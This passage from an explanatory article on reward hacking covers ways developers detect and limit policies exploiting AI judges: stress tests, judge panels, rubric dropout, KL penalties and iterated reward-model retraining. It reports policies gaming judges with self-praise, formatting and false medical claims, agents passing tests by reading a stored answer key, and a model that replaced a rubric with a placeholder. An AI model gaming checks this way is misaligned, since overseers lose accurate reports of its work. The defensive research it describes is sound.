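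The comparison covers only runs with an exploit, so it does not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a run without one. Each run also had only one planted bias, whereas a real judge has many.

Moya and colleagues proved that a training record cannot reveal whether accepted responses are correct. The agent can still succeed because it brings in outside knowledge, for example that self-praise doesn't make an answer better. It is likely to fail where it lacks such knowledge, as with a subtle medical error that gradually becomes more common.

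### Changing the form but not the content

A developer can also test the judge directly with an *evaluator stress test*. The developer changes a response's form but not its content, for example by removing headings and bold type. The judge then scores both versions, and any difference in score comes from the form.

Suppose the average score rises from 0.50 to 0.70 during training. With all formatting removed, the old responses score 0.48 and the new ones 0.53. Only 0.05 of the 0.20 gain remains, so the policy has mostly learned to use formatting that the judge favors.

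Shihab, Akter and Sharma, who published the method in the Findings of ACL 2026, checked it on 1,200 human-annotated cases. Its precision was 74.2 percent, so about one alarm in four was false, and its recall was 78.6 percent, so it missed about one exploit in five. Because people decided what counted as an exploit, this is stronger evidence than a test against another AI model.

Precision would be much lower when an exploit first appears, because few responses would contain it. If a quarter of the 1,200 cases were exploits, these figures imply that the test wrongly flagged about 9 percent of the others. At the same error rates, if only 1 percent of responses contained exploits, about 92 percent of alarms would be false. A developer would learn more from a rise in the overall alarm rate than from individual alarms. In this example, that rate would rise from about 10 percent to 23 percent as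 exploits spread from 1 to 20 percent of responses.

The test cannot detect a judge that rewards bad content. The medical policies of Mahmoud and colleagues raised their scores by adding claims, some of them false, and a new layout would have left those claims in place. Some changes of form also improve a response, since a numbered list can be easier to follow than a long paragraph.

A developer can also change the judge's instructions, rather than the response, and see which scores fall sharply. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes policies that learned to assert that their answers were correct or met the rubric. A keyword search flagged 3,082 such responses. When Qwen3-32B graded them again, with instructions not to reward these assertions alone, their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. However, a keyword search can find only wordings that somebody has thought of.

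The same policies showed another sign of trouble, which can be detected without a second judge. Late in one run, all eight responses earned full marks from the rubric on 41.2 percent of prompts. A policy can learn nothing more from the rubric on those prompts, whether the responses are perfect or the judge is too lenient.

An easy way to detect tampering is to include a test case that no honest system can pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an accidental example among 47 contract-review cases, where the answer key treated an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. AI agents passed all 47 cases, including this one, because they had found the answer key in stored files. Without access to the files, they passed 68.1 percent.

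### Several judges instead of one

Finding an exploit does not remove the judge's preference for it. One remedy is to average the scores of several judges, in the hope that the policy cannot fool them all. This works poorly if the judges make the same mistakes, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that correlated errors can leave a large panel with few effective votes. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have a correlation of r are worth

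n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. With r = 0.3, a panel of 32 is worth about three.

In October, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested panels of two judges in *Judging the Judges*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical rubrics and measured the result on the English part of HealthBench, where the untrained model scored 0.257. Models trained with a single judge scored between 0.296 and 0.339. Training on the average of the ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 0.307, between the scores from training with each judge alone (0.296 and 0.338).

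The researchers then ignored any response on which the two judges differed by more than 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5, giving it the average reward of the others in its group so that its advantage was zero. This affected about 5 percent of responses and raised the score to 0.347. The score reached 0.364 when they used another pair of judges and gave more weight to whichever rating was more certain.

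The method seems sensitive to the exact cutoff. On a sample of 1,000 questions, ignoring disagreements of more than 1.2 points raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but a cutoff of 1.0 lowered it to 0.301 and one of 1.4 lowered it to 0.273. The researchers chose 1.2 because it worked best on questions from the same benchmark, so part of the improvement may be due to chance. On science questions with an answer key, the best panel scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, which is not a statistically significant difference. No people compared the policies. GPT-4o-mini, one of the training judges, also graded the medical answers, though the method still ranked first when a model from another family regraded them.

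Disagreement between the judges cannot reveal a bias they share. Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that the filter may also discard a response because one judge spotted a danger the other missed.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to vary the reward with only one judge. At each training step, the method removes a random subset of each rubric's criteria, the same ones for every response to a prompt. Removing 30 to 50 percent worked best according to a stronger gold judge, and the score on the full rubric stayed close to that of ordinary training. The method may work because a trick aimed at one criterion no longer reliably earns reward. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, models likewise did not exploit the word "python" when it worked only half the time. A trick that satisfies every criterion would still be rewarded, and dropping criteria cannot add one that the rubric's author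 forgot.

### Staying close to the start and stopping early

A KL penalty discourages every move away from the starting policy, whether or not the move is an improvement. If 5 percent of responses contain self-praise and the policy changes only by putting it in all of them, the KL divergence rises by log 20 ≈ 3.0. With a penalty weight of 0.1, this reduces the reward by 0.3, which is less than the bonus of 0.5 in the planted-bias experiments, so training still favors the exploit. A weight of 0.2 would raise the penalty to 0.6 and prevent the exploit, but it would also prevent any equally large, useful change that raised the score by less than 0.6.

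When Liu and colleagues trained policies with their largest non-reasoning judge, none of the penalty weights they tried, from 0.001 to 0.1, prevented exploitation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that weights up to 0.01 made answers less complete and no more appropriate. According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), the penalty limits which policies training can explore. The penalty did reduce harm in the experiment where models learned to copy from documents, so it can be worth trying, but a developer can't assume it works.

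Early stopping means ending training before the policy starts to exploit the judge, on the assumption that it eventually will. It is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy's score usually keeps rising and a hundred final verdicts per checkpoint can reveal only a large drop. Developers can instead use Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap or the auditing agent's date. Stopping also gives up any improvement still to come. In medicine, the policy began to exploit blessings at step 68, when it may have had much left to learn. A developer in that position would do better to repair the judge and resume from an earlier checkpoint.

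### Six attempts to improve a judge's instructions

The easiest repair is to rewrite the judge's instructions. Wahi reports six rounds of rewriting for an AI judge that rated code quality in 54 software directories from 1 to 5. After each round, he compared the judge's ratings with reference ratings.

| Round | Change to the instructions | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
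| 1 | None | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a related fault in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that better descriptions of quality do not help but a fixed order of output does, because it stops the judge from picking a score and then justifying it. The numbers are too small to support much of this. The last round produced only three more matches than the first, although the average error also fell. Senior engineers rated just 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to their ratings rated the rest.

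Putting the explanation first may also make a judge less useful for training, as it usually did in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

Wahi had also tuned the judge's instructions on 15 directories, where the judge matched 80 percent of the ratings. With the same instructions, it matched 51.9 percent on all 54. If the 15 are part of the 54, the judge matched only about 41 percent on the other 39, and a developer who had checked it only on the tuning examples would have thought it almost twice as reliable as it was on new ones.

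Letting an AI model rewrite the instructions carries another risk. In an early version of Wahi's system, the model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 for every rating. Because most human ratings were near the middle of the scale, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty rubric as an improvement.

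Rewritten instructions seem most useful against a flaw the developer can name, such as the empty claims of correctness in *OPD Before RL*. Even then they may fail, as they did when Liu and colleagues warned their gold judge about made-up policies.

### New verdicts in every round

With enough final verdicts, a developer can retrain the proxy on the responses that the policy now writes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of this. Each round went as follows:

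1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold judge picked the better one.
2. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices, always starting from the same untrained version.
3. They trained the policy against the new reward model for 6,000 steps.

They varied what they carried over from earlier rounds. The best results came from training the reward model on the choices from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from its original version each time. With this combination, the proxy's and gold judge's scores moved closer together from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200, but in the fourth it stayed positive.

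More data explains only part of the improvement. Reward models trained on just the latest 1,000 choices also did much better than the first-round model, which was trained on the same number. The newer choices involved responses closer to those the policy would later write.

Continuing to train the previous round's policy worked badly, because a policy that had overoptimized its first reward model rarely recovered, even with a better one. Its responses had become so uniform that training had little variety to select from. In the third and fourth rounds, the average gold score of these policies did not rise above zero. Restarting avoids this but discards what the policy had learned. Averaging the reward models from all rounds was no better than using the latest one, at least when the models were small.

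Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds. As the proxy improves, it has fewer errors left for new choices to correct. Each batch also adds proportionally less data, since the second round doubles the total and the fourth adds only a third. In every round, the two judges began to disagree again once the policy had moved far enough from the responses they had both seen. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds, regardless of what the researchers carried over between rounds.

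The gold judge was a reward model with 7 billion parameters, used in place of people, and the policy had only 410 million. Such a model's judgments are immediate and always consistent. If a maintainer's verdict took three months, four rounds would take a year, and by then the developer would probably want to train a different model.

### Choosing which responses to send

A developer who can run only one round of judging should think about which responses to include. If a judge overrates a kind of response that makes up one in 1,000, a random sample of 200 has only an 18 percent chance of including one, but training could still make that kind of response common.

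Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, bound the harm that the remaining errors can do:

loss ≤ C × Var(Y − r) / (2β)

The loss is how far the trained policy falls short of one trained directly on the final judge's scores, Y, after subtracting the KL penalty, which has weight β. The repaired proxy's score is r, and the variance is over the kind of responses sent to the judge. C is the largest factor by which training could make any response more common than it is among those responses. If training can make a response 500 times as common, C is at least 500.

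One proposed way to keep C small is *envelope sampling*. The developer first trains a trial model against the unrepaired judge, so that responses the judge overrates become common. The developer then samples responses from this model, giving extra weight to the rarer ones, and sends them to experts. After using the experts' verdicts to repair the judge, the developer trains the real policy from the original starting point.

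In a simplified case, 100 bad responses together make up 1 percent of a model's output, and the judge overrates all of them. Each verdict corrects the judge's score only for the response it concerns, and optimization is strong enough to expose the errors. After 7,100 verdicts on ordinary responses, there is still a 95 percent chance that at least a tenth of the trained policy's output will be bad. About 1,540 verdicts on envelope samples give a 95 percent chance of correcting all 100 errors. In experiments with clinical notes and with a task designed to produce flattery, repairing the judge with envelope samples reduced exploitation, while repairing it with samples from the starting model did not.

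The method assumes that the final judge and the repaired proxy both stay close to the original proxy. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that a developer usually can't verify this. If the judge is wrong about most responses, its trial model may be a poor guide to where the repaired judge will fail.

### Why judges age

A repaired judge becomes less accurate over time because newer models make different and often subtler mistakes than the ones it learned to recognize. Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on older answers lost accuracy on newer ones, even though no policy was being trained against those judges.

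A judge's rejections can become less reliable as responses improve, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it rejects 10 percent of good responses and accepts 20 percent of bad ones. When half of all responses are good, 11 percent of its rejections are mistakes. When 90 percent of responses are good, 53 percent of its rejections are mistakes. The judge still scores good responses higher on average, but a developer who reads its rejections to find faults will now see slightly more good responses than bad ones.

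Training an old judge further can be nearly as good as replacing it. Singh and colleagues trained three old judges further on answers from newer models, and their accuracy on such answers differed by 0 to 3.3 points from that of judges trained only on the new answers. Judges trained on new answers also remained usable for older models, with accuracy from 3.3 points below to 2.1 points above that of the old judges.

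New questions reduced judges' accuracy even more than new models did. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were less accurate on questions missing from their training data, by up to 10.2 points. A developer who updates a coding judge therefore needs verdicts on new kinds of tasks as well as on the latest agent's solutions to familiar ones.

### Retraining the proxy or measuring the gap

Every verdict that goes into retraining the proxy is one fewer for measuring what is left of the gap. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, worked out how to divide n verdicts when the goal is a precise estimate of an average. If s verdicts go into training the proxy and the rest into correcting its average, the variance of the estimate is roughly

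V(s) / (n − s)

where V(s) is the variance of the trained proxy's errors. Training lowers V(s), but each further verdict lowers it by less. If V(s) falls in proportion to s^(−0.25), for example, the best choice is to train on a fifth of the verdicts, so a developer with 1,000 would use 200 for training and 800 for measurement.

Ye and colleagues train the proxy to reduce the variance of its errors rather than their mean square, because the correction removes any constant error. On a collection of wine reviews, their method needed 48 to 54 percent fewer human ratings than an estimate from human ratings alone. Unlike a policy, though, the wines did not change in response to the proxy.

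The developer of a coding agent wants to improve the agent as well as measure the gap, which is a reason to use more of the verdicts for retraining the proxy. Cross-fitting lets each verdict serve both purposes, but it helps estimate the average for one fixed policy. Once the agent has trained against the new proxy, it writes different code, and the old verdicts no longer measure its gap. The two uses also need different samples, because retraining benefits from responses that the proxy probably misjudges, while measurement requires a random sample of the agent's ordinary work.

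Small teams feel this conflict most. Wahi set aside 19 of 100 contract cases. Tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the other 81 and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on those 19. His other test sets had room for only four to eight held-out cases, and he held out none from sets with fewer than 20 cases in total.

The developer can train the next proxy on the 800 verdicts in the release sample, as long as it first uses them to estimate the agent's acceptance rate. The next release will need a new sample, because the proxy will already have learned from the old one.
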